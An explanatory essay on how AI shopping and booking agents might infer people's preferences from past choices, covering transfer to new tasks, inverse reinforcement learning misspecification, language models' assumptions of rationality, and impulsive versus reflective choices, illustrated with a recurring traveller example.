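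Barseghyan, Molinari and Teitelbaum (2016), in *Inference under stability of risk preferences*, instead assume that preferences are stable across three lines of insurance. They allow for several theories besides expected utility, and use the stability assumption to help narrow the range of preferences that fit each household's choices. An agent that pools someone's flight and hotel bookings makes a similar assumption. It learns faster if the assumption is right, but otherwise it can end up with a narrow range that excludes the person's actual preferences.

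A study of insurance choices suggests that past choices are a more reasonable guide to new ones when the stakes are similar. Barseghyan, Teitelbaum and Xu (2018) compared households' deductibles on three kinds of property insurance with their limits (the most the insurer will pay) on two kinds of liability insurance. Households' ranking by willingness to bear risk was stable across decisions with stakes of the same magnitude, but not across decisions with very different stakes. Differences in wealth and access to credit didn't seem to explain this.

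That fits the Alcoa results, where the options' incremental costs were broadly similar and people's insurance choices were related. It is also a reason to be careful about using small experiments to guide large decisions. Ellis and Huang's subjects earned an average of $12 for the whole session, including a $5 completion fee, so their lottery choices may be a poor guide to how they would want an agent to invest $100,000.

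### Which methods hold up on new menus

Both the person's consistency and the agent's prediction method matter. A structured model, such as expected utility, assumes a formula for how people choose and estimates a few numbers in it. A flexible method, such as a random forest (which averages the predictions of many decision trees), can fit almost any pattern without such a formula.

In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) compared the two approaches using 44 groups of subjects from 14 papers. For each of several lotteries, the subjects had stated the sure amount of money they considered equally good. The structured models were expected utility and cumulative prospect theory, which also allows for people giving some probabilities too much or too little weight. The flexible methods were random forests and kernel regression, which bases its predictions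 on similar past cases.

When the researchers trained and tested the methods on the same group, the flexible ones were slightly better in 38 of the 44 groups. Prospect theory's error was on average 6% higher than the random forest's, and expected utility's was 21% higher.

They then trained each method on one group, tested it on another, and divided its error by the lowest error that any of the methods achieved when fitted directly to the new group. For prospect theory, this ratio was 1.02 at the 5th percentile and 2.62 at the 95th, compared with 1.02 and 6.42 for the random forest. The random forest transferred just as well in good cases but much worse in bad ones, which would matter a great deal for an agent spending someone's money.

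Andrews and colleagues found that structured models had an advantage over flexible methods when the lotteries changed. Thirty of their groups, however, came from a single study that used almost the same 27 lotteries in 30 countries. When they moved the methods between these groups, structured and flexible methods had indistinguishable ranges of error, although people in different countries valued the lotteries differently. Memorising the quirks of a particular group therefore can't fully explain why flexible methods fail.

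In their example, someone values a 50% chance of $10 at $3, and this is the only observation. A new lottery pays $20 with 10% probability and $10 otherwise. A decision tree trained on the first lottery predicts $3 again, although the new lottery never pays less than $10. An expected utility model fitted to the same observation predicts a little under $11, because its formula relates the two lotteries.

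The gap was widest when an important feature hadn't varied in the training data. In three groups, every lottery had the same two prizes and only the probabilities changed. A simple rule fitted to the results predicts that a random forest trained on one of these groups will have 5.47 times the error of prospect theory, compared with 1.43 times for the other groups. The traveller's bookings have a similar weakness. They only include savings of 3 and 4 hours, so a method that copies the closest booking has little basis for judging a saving of 9 hours.

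A structured model can also go wrong on a new task. A weighted sum will value the ninth hour to Sydney at $35 whether or not that's right, and its output doesn't show that it has gone beyond the data. Andrews and colleagues tested transfer between groups of people, not from one person's old tasks to a new one, and they didn't test language models. A language model has enough general knowledge not to value the second lottery at $3, so it might transfer better than a random forest. But it might also fill the gaps in one person's record with what people usually want.

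Flexible methods benefit from a more varied record. When Andrews and colleagues trained models on three groups instead of one, the structured models' advantage over flexible ones shrank. The traveller's agent may learn more from one long-haul booking than from several more short ones.

### Decisions with many attributes

A handful of attributes can often describe a flight, but not a home. In *Artificial Intelligence Clones*, Liang (2025) models what happens when an AI searches on someone's behalf using an imperfect copy of that person. Her main example is dating, but she also applies the model to buying a home.

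The family's ideal home is a point in a space with *k* dimensions, one for each attribute. The homes on the market are scattered evenly through a ball of radius 1 around that point, and the family wants the closest one. If family members visit a home, they can judge its distance perfectly, but they can visit only a few. The AI can consider any number of homes, but it sees both the ideal and each home with errors:

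$$Y_0 = x_0 + \varepsilon_0, \qquad Y_i = X_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here *x*₀ is the family's ideal, *X*ᵢ is a home, and *Y*₀ and *Y*ᵢ are the AI's versions of them. The errors are independent and have variance *σ*² on every attribute. The AI recommends the home whose *Y*ᵢ is closest to *Y*₀.

Liang proves that the family can always do better than the AI by visiting some finite number of homes, however many the AI searches. With enough listings, the AI can find a home that looks like a perfect match, but part of the match will come from errors that happen to cancel out. With a single attribute and a *σ* of 0.05, the family would have to visit 17 homes to do better. Two visits are enough when there are many attributes, and in a simulation with a *σ*² of 0.05 and 10,000 candidates, that took about 150.

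With *k* attributes, the errors add an average of 2*kσ*² to the squared distance between the AI's version of the ideal and its version of a home. For 150 attributes that is 15, while the true squared distance is never more than 1, so the AI is choosing mostly on noise.

Visiting homes helps less than this result suggests. With 150 attributes, a random home is on average 0.993 from the ideal and the better of two is 0.990 away, so visiting two homes barely improves on picking one at random. The model also keeps every home within the same distance of the ideal however many attributes there are. As attributes are added, homes therefore differ less on each one, while the AI's error on each stays the same. By 150 attributes, the variance of the error is more than seven times the variance between homes. If the AI became more accurate as the differences shrank, a wide search could remain useful.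 Liang shows that, for any fixed number of attributes, the AI's best match approaches the ideal as its errors disappear.

She also points out that her result has little practical relevance if only a few attributes matter, or if a few predict the rest. This is probably true of flights for most people. It may be less true of homes, although a buyer who cares mainly about price, location and the number of bedrooms is also in a very different situation from the simulation, where 150 attributes matter equally.

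Where many attributes matter, Liang conjectures that a shortlist of homes drawn up by the AI would be little better than a random selection. In an extension of the model, the AI also favours candidates it has more accurate data about, even when they are no more suitable than others. So it could choose a home with a detailed listing over an equally good one with a sparse listing.

### Using preferences from one kind of task in another

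A model fitted to a person's flight bookings has no weight for breakfast or room size, so it can't rank hotels until someone decides how flight preferences relate to hotel preferences. A language model doesn't need that step. If its prompt contains the flight bookings and a request for a hotel, it might infer that someone who pays to avoid layovers would also pay to stay near the station. That inference could be right, but the traveller may never see the assumption behind it.

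The experiments described so far give little evidence on whether such guesses work. Ellis and Huang tested their agents on lotteries much like the earlier ones, and Kim and colleagues used new budget problems of the same type. The models that Qiu and colleagues trained on flights also did better with hotels, but they saw each user's hotel choices before recommending more hotels, so the experiment did not test whether they could infer a traveller's taste in hotels from that traveller's flight choices.

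A test of this would need a control, because an agent can recommend good hotels without using the record. *Who are you?* (2026), which compares AI impersonations of people with impersonations by their friends, cites work by Peng and colleagues covering 19 pre-registered studies. One distortion they identified is that a model can match a population without matching the individuals in it. An agent with this fault could do well on hotels because most people like clean, quiet rooms.

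The researchers could give the agent the traveller's own flight bookings in one condition, a stranger's in another and none in a third. If the traveller's bookings didn't improve its predictions more than the stranger's, nothing specific to the traveller would have carried over to the new task. If the stranger's bookings made its predictions worse than having none, the agent would be relying too heavily on whatever record it was given.

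The same design can show when an agent applies preferences where they don't belong. Suppose the traveller always buys the cheapest ticket and asks the agent to choose a car seat for their child. The agent might pick the cheapest one, although being thrifty about an hour's comfort is weak evidence of how much a parent will pay for safety. Or it might choose a colleague's leaving present to suit the traveller's taste instead of the colleague's. In the earlier table's terms, the agent has assumed a correlation near 1 where the true one may be near 0, and it would have done better to ignore the record.

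Leaving irrelevant bookings out of the prompt would prevent some of these mistakes, but the operator would have to decide in advance what counts as irrelevant. Knowing the reason for a preference makes this easier. A peanut allergy applies to groceries, restaurants and airline meals, but not to hotels that don't serve food. A habit of buying the cheapest ticket might come from a tight budget, which would affect nearly every purchase, or from not minding discomfort on short flights, which would affect very few. The bookings look the same in both cases, so the agent should ask the person why they buy the cheapest ticket.

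### Judging whether a task is close enough

The evidence suggests checking four things before relying on a record of past choices: whether the new options have the same attributes as the old ones, whether the values of those attributes overlap, whether the stakes are similar, and whether the purpose is the same. The table applies these checks to someone whose record consists of short flights that they took alone and paid for themselves.

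| New task | Same attributes | Overlapping ranges | Similar stakes | Same purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another short trip alone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flight to Sydney alone | Yes | No | Somewhat higher | Yes |
| Short trip for an employer | Yes | Yes | Yes, but someone else pays | No |
| Short trip with a small child | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
| Hotel for a short trip | Mostly not | Price only | Yes | Yes |
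| Retirement savings | No | No | Far higher | No |

The ranges have to overlap for combinations of attributes as well as for each attribute alone. If the traveller has seen only cheap flights with two stops and expensive direct ones, a cheap direct flight is new even though its price and number of stops are familiar. Purpose includes who is travelling and who pays. Even when a task matches on all four counts, the traveller's preferences may have changed if the last booking was years ago.

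The record can still be useful when the new task differs from the old ones, but what the agent should do next depends on the difference. If an attribute is new, the agent can start from other people's choices and ask the traveller about that attribute. If the purpose is new, it can keep a separate estimate of the traveller's preferences for that purpose and use the old estimate only to the extent that the two are correlated. If the stakes are much higher, it should be less sure of what it has learned and let the traveller make the final decision.

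For a value outside the old range, a single question may be enough. Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that all 9 hours saved on the flight to Sydney are worth $35 each or that the hours after the fourth are worth half as much. The saving is worth about $271 on average, so without asking, the agent would pay the extra $250. If the later hours are worth half as much, the traveller would lose $22.50. Asking first would avoid that loss half the time, so it is worth doing if the interruption costs the traveller less than about $11.

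## Why the agent must assume how people make mistakes

Suppose the traveller books through a site that shows fares on its first screen and layovers only on a second. They have had many chances to pay $70 more for a flight that saves 4 hours, and have done so 18% of the time. Under the logit model with the $20 noise level, a traveller who values an hour at $10 would choose the faster flight at this rate. A traveller who values an hour at $35 would choose it at the same rate if they opened the second screen only 16% of the time and otherwise compared fares alone.

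The agent reads both screens, so it needs to know which explanation is right. If the traveller cares little about time, the 4 hours are worth $40 to them and the agent should buy the cheaper flight. If they have been overlooking layovers, the 4 hours are worth $140 and the agent should pay the extra $70. More bookings at the same prices would only confirm the 18%, which fits both explanations.

Bookings at other prices help tell the two travellers apart, but only if the agent also assumes how the price gap affects how often people open the second screen. When the faster flight costs $30 more, the traveller who cares little about time takes it 62% of the time, while the one who overlooks layovers takes it 31% of the time if they open the second screen as rarely as before. But people may check the details more often when fares are close. A traveller who values an hour at $35, and opens the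 second screen 54% of the time at a $30 gap and 16% at a $70 gap, would also take the faster flight 62% of the time at the $30 gap and 18% at the $70 gap.

### Rewards and planners

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the problem is much more general. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner. The reward function gives each action in each situation a number for how much the person wants it. The planner turns a reward function into behaviour, and it contains all of the person's skill, oversights and biases. Behaviour here means what the person would do in every situation they could face. A planner *p* and a reward function *R* fit the behaviour *π* when

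$$p(R) = \pi$$

The argument has three premises:

1. A reward function and a planner produce a person's behaviour together, and an observer sees only the behaviour.
2. Many pairs of planner and reward function fit the same behaviour.
3. Preferring the simplest pair doesn't select the reasonable one.

If all three are true, an agent can't learn what someone wants from their behaviour alone, no matter how much of it the agent sees. Its designers have to add an assumption about what people want or how they make mistakes, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. They compare this to David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is.

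The second premise has a short proof. Any reward function, such as one that favours the longest possible layover, fits the traveller's behaviour when paired with a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs that behaviour. Rejecting this absurd planner requires some prior idea of how people plan.

Suppose the traveller uses two sites. Site A doesn't show layovers until the second screen, and the traveller buys the cheaper flight there, which has a 4-hour layover. Site B shows the layover beside the fare, and the traveller pays $80 more to avoid it. The table lists five explanations for these choices, each with a reward function and the flight an agent would book on each site if it acted on that function.

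| Explanation | What the traveller wants | How they choose | Agent on site A | Agent on site B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | To save time, at $35 an hour | Takes the best flight, judging by the first screen | Faster | Faster |
| Fully rational | Whatever they did on each site | Takes what they want most | Cheaper | Faster |
| Anti-rational | The opposite of what they did on each site | Takes what they want least | Faster | Cheaper |
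| Indifferent | Nothing | Follows a fixed list of choices | Either | Either |
| Reversed | To waste time and money | Takes the worst flight, judging by the first screen | Cheaper | Cheaper |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the three middle rows degenerate because in each, either the planner or the reward function is trivial. The last row takes the reasonable explanation and reverses both what the traveller wants and how they pursue it, so the reversals cancel out. All five explanations fit the traveller's choices, but depending on which one the agent assumes, it could recommend any possible combination of flights.

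A well-chosen question could narrow down the traveller's preferences when only a few bookings were available, or when stops and hours always rose together. No question about which flight they would take can do that here, because the explanations can agree on every choice the traveller would ever make. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a result by Everitt and colleagues that, whatever an agent does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss. Observing behaviour doesn't rule that reward function out.

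### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

Scientists often have several theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Running the planner on the reward function in any pair that fits the traveller reproduces their behaviour, so no such pair can be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. Each degenerate pair consists of that description plus a short instruction, such as "want whatever this list contains," so it is about as simple as any pair can be. Counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem.

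The proof holds only for programming languages in which such instructions are short. Someone could invent a language that abbreviates the reasonable pair to a single symbol, but they would already have to know which pair is reasonable.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that the reasonable pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. A realistic planner has to specify how strong each bias is. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human planning would have to include the size of the effect for each. People also disagree about which choices are mistakes. When Slovic and Tversky asked about Allais's puzzle, people gave different answers about what was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

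These are good reasons to expect complexity, though someone could still find a short theory of human error. Even then, the reversed traveller would remain a problem, because reversing a pair takes only two minus signs. This is the most troubling part of the result, since an agent that got the sign wrong would work against the person.

Two minus signs might still matter, because a common way to turn simplicity into probability halves an explanation's weight for every extra bit of program. Ten extra bits would make the reversed pair about a thousand times less likely. But the reversed pair could be shorter in some programming languages, and the traveller's behaviour gives no reason to prefer one language over another.

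### When copying the person isn't enough

An agent can predict what someone will choose without separating that person's wishes from their mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and their proof assumes that the observer can already predict the person perfectly.

*Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice* (2024) is an example of prediction without such a separation. The researchers trained a language model to calculate expected values, with probabilities and amounts that appeared about as often as they do in real life. The model's internal representations then predicted people's choices better than many existing behavioural models did, both for gambles and for choices between smaller, sooner payments and larger, later ones.

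Copying past choices is probably good enough for a household that reorders the same groceries every week, but not when the agent should do better than the person. An agent that copies the traveller on site A will usually buy the long layover, even though it has read the second screen. If an hour is worth $35 to the traveller, each of these purchases costs them $70 in the opening example. The agent would still score well on match rate, because the held-out choices contain the same oversight.

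Copying also fails when the cause of the error changes. If site A moves layover information to its first screen, a traveller who had been overlooking layovers will start paying to avoid them, while one who doesn't mind them will carry on as before. An agent that has only seen choices made before the change can't predict which will happen.

### Which assumptions would be enough

In the two-site example, modest assumptions are enough to identify the reasonable explanation. Suppose the traveller chooses the better flight more often than the worse one when they can see everything relevant. On site B they could see the layover and paid to avoid it, so they aren't anti-rational or reversed. If they have paid the $80 several times, they aren't indifferent either, because someone who wanted nothing would have no reason to keep paying.

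The fully rational explanation is still consistent with this assumption, but it implies that the traveller dislikes a layover when booking on site B and likes the same layover when booking on site A. To reject that explanation, the agent must also assume that a 4-hour layover is equally unpleasant whichever screen showed it. Under both assumptions, the choice on site B shows that an hour is worth at least $20 to the traveller, and the choice on site A looks like an oversight.

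Hardly anyone would dispute either assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann are hopeful that minimal assumptions and enough data could reveal what a person wants, and they point out that people often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational. Choice data is therefore still useful under their result, but designers have to add assumptions that the data can't supply, and more data won't correct those assumptions if they are wrong.

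Other kinds of evidence can help too. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet with a strong hand. She may want the money and believe, based on the odds, that her opponent Bob has a weaker hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and believe, based on his confident manner, that his hand is stronger. She calls in both cases, but her goals are opposite. Someone who could inspect the procedure her mind used to decide might be able to tell which goal she had, if they knew what the parts of that procedure represented.

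An agent can't observe what the traveller noticed, but it may have a record of their clicks. If the traveller never opened site A's second screen, they can't have weighed the layover unless they knew the route well enough to guess it. The agent could also ask, "This flight has a 4-hour layover. Would you pay $70 to avoid it?" Suppose the agent thinks the traveller is equally likely to have overlooked the layover or to value an hour at only $10. Without asking, it would buy the faster flight, and the traveller would lose $30 if they really did value an hour at $10. A truthful answer would prevent that loss half the time, so it is worth $15 on average.

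Answering a question is also behaviour, so the argument still partly applies. An anti-rational traveller would give the wrong answer on purpose. The agent has to assume that people usually answer plain questions truthfully. That is reasonable when the question is about a layover, but less reasonable when it is about the reasons for their choices, as the professionals who overrated urgency showed.

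### How far a wrong model spoils the estimate

An agent that assumes the traveller always sees the layover has a misspecified model, meaning a wrong assumption about how preferences produce choices. Computer scientists have studied the effects of such errors in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what someone wants from a series of actions, such as the turns a driver takes. The usual model there, Boltzmann rationality, applies the logit model to each action.

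*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows exactly which wrong assumptions about the person each standard model tolerates when the observer has unlimited data. A model that assumes people always act optimally tolerates none. The logit model still identifies the best behaviour as long as, in every situation, the person takes the best action more often than any other. If the observer also needs to correctly rank all the other ways of behaving, the logit model tolerates only a wrong noise level.

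The traveller who opens the second screen 16% of the time doesn't meet the condition, because they usually take the worse flight. If they opened it 70% of the time, they would take the faster flight in 69% of cases, and a logit model would correctly rank it higher. But the model's estimate for the value of an hour would be about $21 instead of $35. An agent using that estimate would turn down a flight that saved 4 hours for $120, although the saving is worth $140 to them. The theorem doesn't rule out this mistake, because it guarantees the right behaviour only in the environment where the person was observed. Skalse and Abate prove that none of the standard models can guarantee the right behaviour in an environment where actions have different consequences, even if the model of the person is correct.

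Nearly all models also need the right discount rate, which measures how much less people value future benefits than present ones. Suppose the traveller refuses to pay an airline $50 for a card that would save them $60 in a year. An agent that assumes a rate of 5% values the saving at $57 today, and may conclude that the traveller dislikes the airline. At 25% the saving is worth only $48, so the refusal makes sense whatever they think of the airline.

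These results use a strict standard, under which an inferred reward function is either equivalent to the true one or not. The 2022 paper leaves open whether a slightly wrong discount rate would do only slight harm. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the error on a scale from 0, for two reward functions that rank all behaviour identically, to 1. They conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors.

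Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although they begin with a similar warning. They prove that when actions vary continuously, such as how hard to press a pedal, the inferred preferences can be badly wrong even if the person behaves almost exactly as the model assumes. For any dataset and any margin, however small, some pattern of human behaviour lies within that margin of the assumed one but makes the squared error in the inferred preferences more than half its maximum. The proof places the person's bias on exactly the actions in the dataset, which is unlikely to happen with real biases.

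Their second theorem excludes such cases with a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising the value of time has begun to make an action less attractive to someone, raising it further can't make the action more attractive again. The average error is then limited by

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2\right] \le \frac{2}{c}\,D$$

where *θ\** stands for the person's true preferences and *θ̃* for the inferred ones. *D* measures how far the person's actual choice probabilities are from the assumed ones, and *c* is larger when choices depend more sharply on preferences. Halving *D* halves the limit, so improving the model of the person reliably pays off. Hong and colleagues found that many natural biases meet the condition, but they also give a simple navigation problem that doesn't.

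The test of this prediction used small grid worlds, where simulated people headed for a goal but had a 30% chance of slipping in an unintended direction at each step. Some underestimated the chance of slipping, and others gave too much weight to nearby rewards. The error in the inferred value of the goal grew gradually with the error in the model of the person.

Ten real people then played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a pad. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players and had an algorithm infer the pad's location from the program's behaviour. The more closely the algorithm's assumptions matched the players' behaviour, the better it located the pad.

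Each of these experiments had only one unknown number, either the value of the goal or the location of the pad. A traveller has several weights, and a mistake about one can distort the estimates of the others. Skalse and Abate also object to measuring error by squared distance. Multiplying every weight by ten moves the weights far from their original values without changing which option is best. Two sets of tiny weights can also be close together and still rank all the options in opposite orders. Hong and colleagues assume that the data single out one best-fitting reward function, but Skalse and Abate add that real data rarely do.

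Skalse and Abate ask what an observer can guarantee, while Hong and colleagues mostly ask what happens on average, so they disagree less than they appear to. Neither result is very reassuring about the hidden layover, because the model's error there is large. At $35 an hour, the logit model predicts that the traveller will pay the extra $70 in 97% of cases, but they do so in 18%.

Knowing what kind of mistake people make may matter more than knowing its exact size. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated people with various biases, including in a driving task. The observer inferred their preferences far less accurately when it assumed the logit model than when it was given the true bias. But in many cases, an observer that assumed the right type of bias with the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed the logit model.

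If an agent knows that the traveller sometimes misses the second screen, but thinks they open it 20% of the time instead of 16%, it will estimate the value of an hour at about $24. That is much closer to $35 than the $10 it would get by assuming the traveller sees everything, and it leads to the right decision on the $70 offer. But the error of 4 percentage points still changes the estimate by $11.

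Designers can also be wrong about which options the person was choosing from, for example by assuming that the traveller saw every flight on offer. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues that found such mistakes are catastrophic in some cases.

### What language models assume about people

An agent that simply puts past choices in a language model's prompt has no explicit model of human error, but its predictions still imply one. To find out what that model is, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, asked language models to predict people's choices between two gambles. They used 9,831 such problems, each answered by at least 15 people. They then measured how closely the predictions correlated with people's actual choices, and with the rule of always taking the gamble that pays more on average. A correlation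 of 1 would mean perfect agreement.

| Predictions | Correlation with people's choices | Correlation with the highest-average rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, answering directly | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning first | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, answering directly | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, reasoning first | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3 8B, reasoning first | 0.46 | 0.57 |

People's choices correlated only 0.48 with the rule. Reasoning step by step brought the predictions somewhat closer to people's choices but much closer to the rule. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 Turbo sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities. When the researchers asked GPT-4o what monkeys would choose, its answers were less rational and closer to what humans had done.

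An agent usually has to infer preferences from choices, which is the reverse of predicting a gamble. Liu and colleagues tested this too, by having models judge which of 47 choices between groups of sweets showed the strongest liking. Someone who takes a sweet over two others, for example, probably likes it more than someone who takes it over a single alternative. GPT-4o's ranking, with reasoning, correlated at 0.97 with people's rankings and at 0.95 with those of a rational model. With electric shocks instead of sweets, its correlation with people's rankings was 0.87.

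So people, too, tend to assume that others choose rationally. A human assistant who saw only the traveller's purchases on site A might also conclude that the traveller doesn't mind long layovers. The experiment measured agreement between observers but didn't check whether either was right about anyone's tastes, so the 0.97 isn't evidence that GPT-4o can tell a preference from a mistake.

All of these models date from 2024, and the evidence on newer ones is less direct. *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and the player closest to some fraction of the average, such as two-thirds, wins. Someone who expects the others to think hard should pick a low number. The paper found that the models tend to treat their opponents as more sophisticated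 than human players do. But a model that had memorised the textbook solution, 0, would also pick low numbers, whatever it predicted about its opponents. The paper also mentions a different game in which language models are less sophisticated than people.

Other studies look at the choices models make for themselves. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2.5 took a gamble at least 94% of the time when it paid more on average than a sure amount, and at most 10% of the time when it paid less. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed averages less closely, taking the gamble 84% and 11% of the time. When the average payoff equaled the sure amount, most models preferred the sure amount, as cautious people do.

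*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) reports that most of the models it tested resembled humans in their attitude to risk and how they weighted probabilities. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested models with a large set of experiments that psychologists and economists had designed to reveal human biases. As models became larger or more advanced, their answers to questions about preferences became more human-like, but the large, advanced models often answered questions about beliefs rationally.

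A model's own choices are only a rough guide to what it expects people to choose. The two were similar in Liu and colleagues' experiments. When GPT-4o reasoned first, its choices had a correlation of 0.90 with the highest-average rule, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.94. That may not hold for newer models, which could gamble by the averages and still predict that people won't. GPT-5's failure to learn disappointment aversion from simulated investors suggests that models still tend to predict that people choose by the averages. But Claude Opus 4.5 predicted real people's lottery choices about as well as a fitted risk model after seeing 13 of their earlier choices. Giving current models the 9,831 gambles would test this more directly.

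An operator who uses a prompt can state the likely source of error there, for example that site A hides layovers until the second screen. To check whether the note works, the operator could give the agent the same bookings with and without it and compare the flights it recommends. If the recommendations don't change, the agent is probably still treating the overlooked layovers as a preference, and the operator should leave site A's bookings out of the estimate.

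## When people choose what they would not endorse

The traveller who overlooked a 4-hour layover would have booked a different flight if site A had shown it. But better information doesn't prevent every choice that people regret. Suppose a shopper plans each Sunday to buy one small bag of crisps for the week. On weekday evenings they order a large bag for delivery, eat it all and wish they hadn't. They know the size of the bag and how they will feel afterwards, but they do the same thing the next week.

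Slips, such as tapping the wrong item, are rare and hard to predict, so an agent that buys whatever the person is most likely to choose will avoid repeating most of them. But the evening orders are regular, so an agent that predicts better will repeat more of them. If the shopper ordered a large bag on 70 of 100 evenings and a small one on the rest, and regretted 60 of the large bags, an agent with a perfect match rate would buy all 60 of the regretted bags. An agent that always bought the small bag would have a match rate of 30%, but the shopper might well prefer it.

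### Choices that depend on the menu

Some choices look inconsistent even though the person stands by them. The economist Amartya Sen described a guest who takes an apple from a bowl that holds two, but takes nothing when only one is left, because taking the last apple would be rude. In another example, a visitor accepts an acquaintance's offer of tea, but goes home if the acquaintance offers either tea or cocaine. The visitor likes tea just as much in both cases, but learns something about the acquaintance from the offer of cocaine.

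The logit model can't represent either case properly. Under it, the odds of staying for tea depend only on how the visitor values tea and leaving:

$$\frac{P(\text{tea})}{P(\text{leave})} = \exp(u_{\text{tea}} - u_{\text{leave}})$$

A third option can't change that ratio. An agent that fitted the model to both visits would conclude that the visitor has no strong feelings about tea.

Similarly, when a client pays for the hotel, the traveller may avoid the most expensive room on the list, whatever it costs. They might then take a $180 room when the list goes up to $240, but a $140 room when it stops at $180. The agent can account for this by adding an attribute for being the most expensive option. But with enough added attributes, it could make any choices look consistent, even the bookings on site A where the traveller overlooked a layover. The bookings alone can't show which of these attributes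 the traveller would defend.

### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, ask what happens when someone well-meaning treats consumption as preference. They start with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping the host will move it out of reach. If the guest had finished a bowl of salad, refilling it would probably be right.

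The model describes people scrolling through online content, but it applies equally well to a guest eating chips by the handful. It divides the guest into two selves. The reflective self looks ahead and decides whether to start eating, and the model treats its judgment as the measure of the guest's welfare. The impulsive self reacts only to the most recent handful.

Each handful is worth *v* on average to the reflective self while the appetite lasts, and eating it costs *W*, the value of what the guest gives up by continuing. After each handful, the appetite continues with probability *q*. There is also a probability *p* that the handful triggers the impulsive self, in which case the guest takes another without considering whether to stop. The guest's evening then has two phases:

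1. While the appetite lasts, the guest eats 1/(1 − *q*) handfuls on average and gains *v* − *W* from each.
2. Once it has gone, the guest would like to stop, but can do so only after a handful that doesn't trigger the impulsive self. They eat another *p*/(1 − *p*) handfuls on average and lose *W* on each.

Adding the two phases gives

$$\text{welfare} = \frac{v - W}{1 - q} - \frac{pW}{1 - p}, \qquad \text{consumption} = \frac{1}{1 - q} + \frac{p}{1 - p}$$

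A higher *p* raises consumption and lowers welfare. If welfare would be negative, the reflective self avoids the chips, so consumption and welfare are both zero. The table uses made-up values of *v* = 2, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.9.

| Chance that a handful triggers the impulsive self | Handfuls the guest wanted | Handfuls after that | Total | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 10 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
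| 80% | 10 | 4 | 14 | 6 |
| 90% | 10 | 9 | 19 | 1 |
| 95% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a host kept making the chips more tempting, consumption would rise from 10 handfuls to 20, then fall suddenly to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only *p* varies, the value of *p* that maximises consumption leaves the guest with zero welfare, just as well off as without any chips. With these numbers, that value is about 91%.

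Consumption can also rise because the guest's appetite lasts longer. If the impulsive self never acts and *q* is about 0.947, the guest again eats 19 handfuls, but their welfare is 19 instead of 1. The host can't tell these two evenings apart from the amount eaten.

More tempting food can also be more enjoyable. Suppose *v* rises from 2 to 3 as *p* goes from 0 to 100%. Welfare then peaks at 14.7, when *p* is 68% and the guest eats about 12 handfuls. Consumption keeps rising until *p* is 95% and the guest eats about 30, and by then welfare has fallen to zero. So higher consumption indicates higher welfare only until *p* reaches 68%, and an agent would need to know where that point is.

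The host in this model does harm without trying to sell chips. A shopping agent with no commercial motive could do the same harm by restocking whatever the household finishes fastest. But the model assumes that the reflective self is right, so it can't show that someone who enjoys a large bag of chips is making a mistake.

### Inferring what the person wanted

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argue in *The Inversion Problem* (2023) that algorithms should infer mental states and not only predict behaviour. They imagine a smart pantry that restocks a kitchen according to what its owner eats. The owner has a weakness for Doritos and keeps it in check by buying only small bags. The pantry is supposed to learn what the owner prefers, but it learns only what they will eat, so it gradually replaces the small bags with large ones and the owner eats far more than they want to.

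Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues think a purchase usually needs interpretation to show what someone prefers, even though it seems not to. By a preference they mean what someone would choose if they chose more deliberately. They compare the problem to sonar. A submarine's instruments record how long a sound takes to return, and the crew need the physics of sound in water to turn that time into a distance. Inferring a preference from a purchase similarly requires a theory of how people come to buy things they don't want. Without that theory, data on more purchases only improves the prediction of the next purchase.

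The same problem arises with experts. Radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning, so an algorithm trained to reproduce their diagnoses also learns the mistakes they make when tired. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues know of no such algorithm that accounts for fatigue, and most developers don't record how many hours the radiologists had worked. A shopping log has a similar gap if it leaves out the time of day or how long the person looked at the page.

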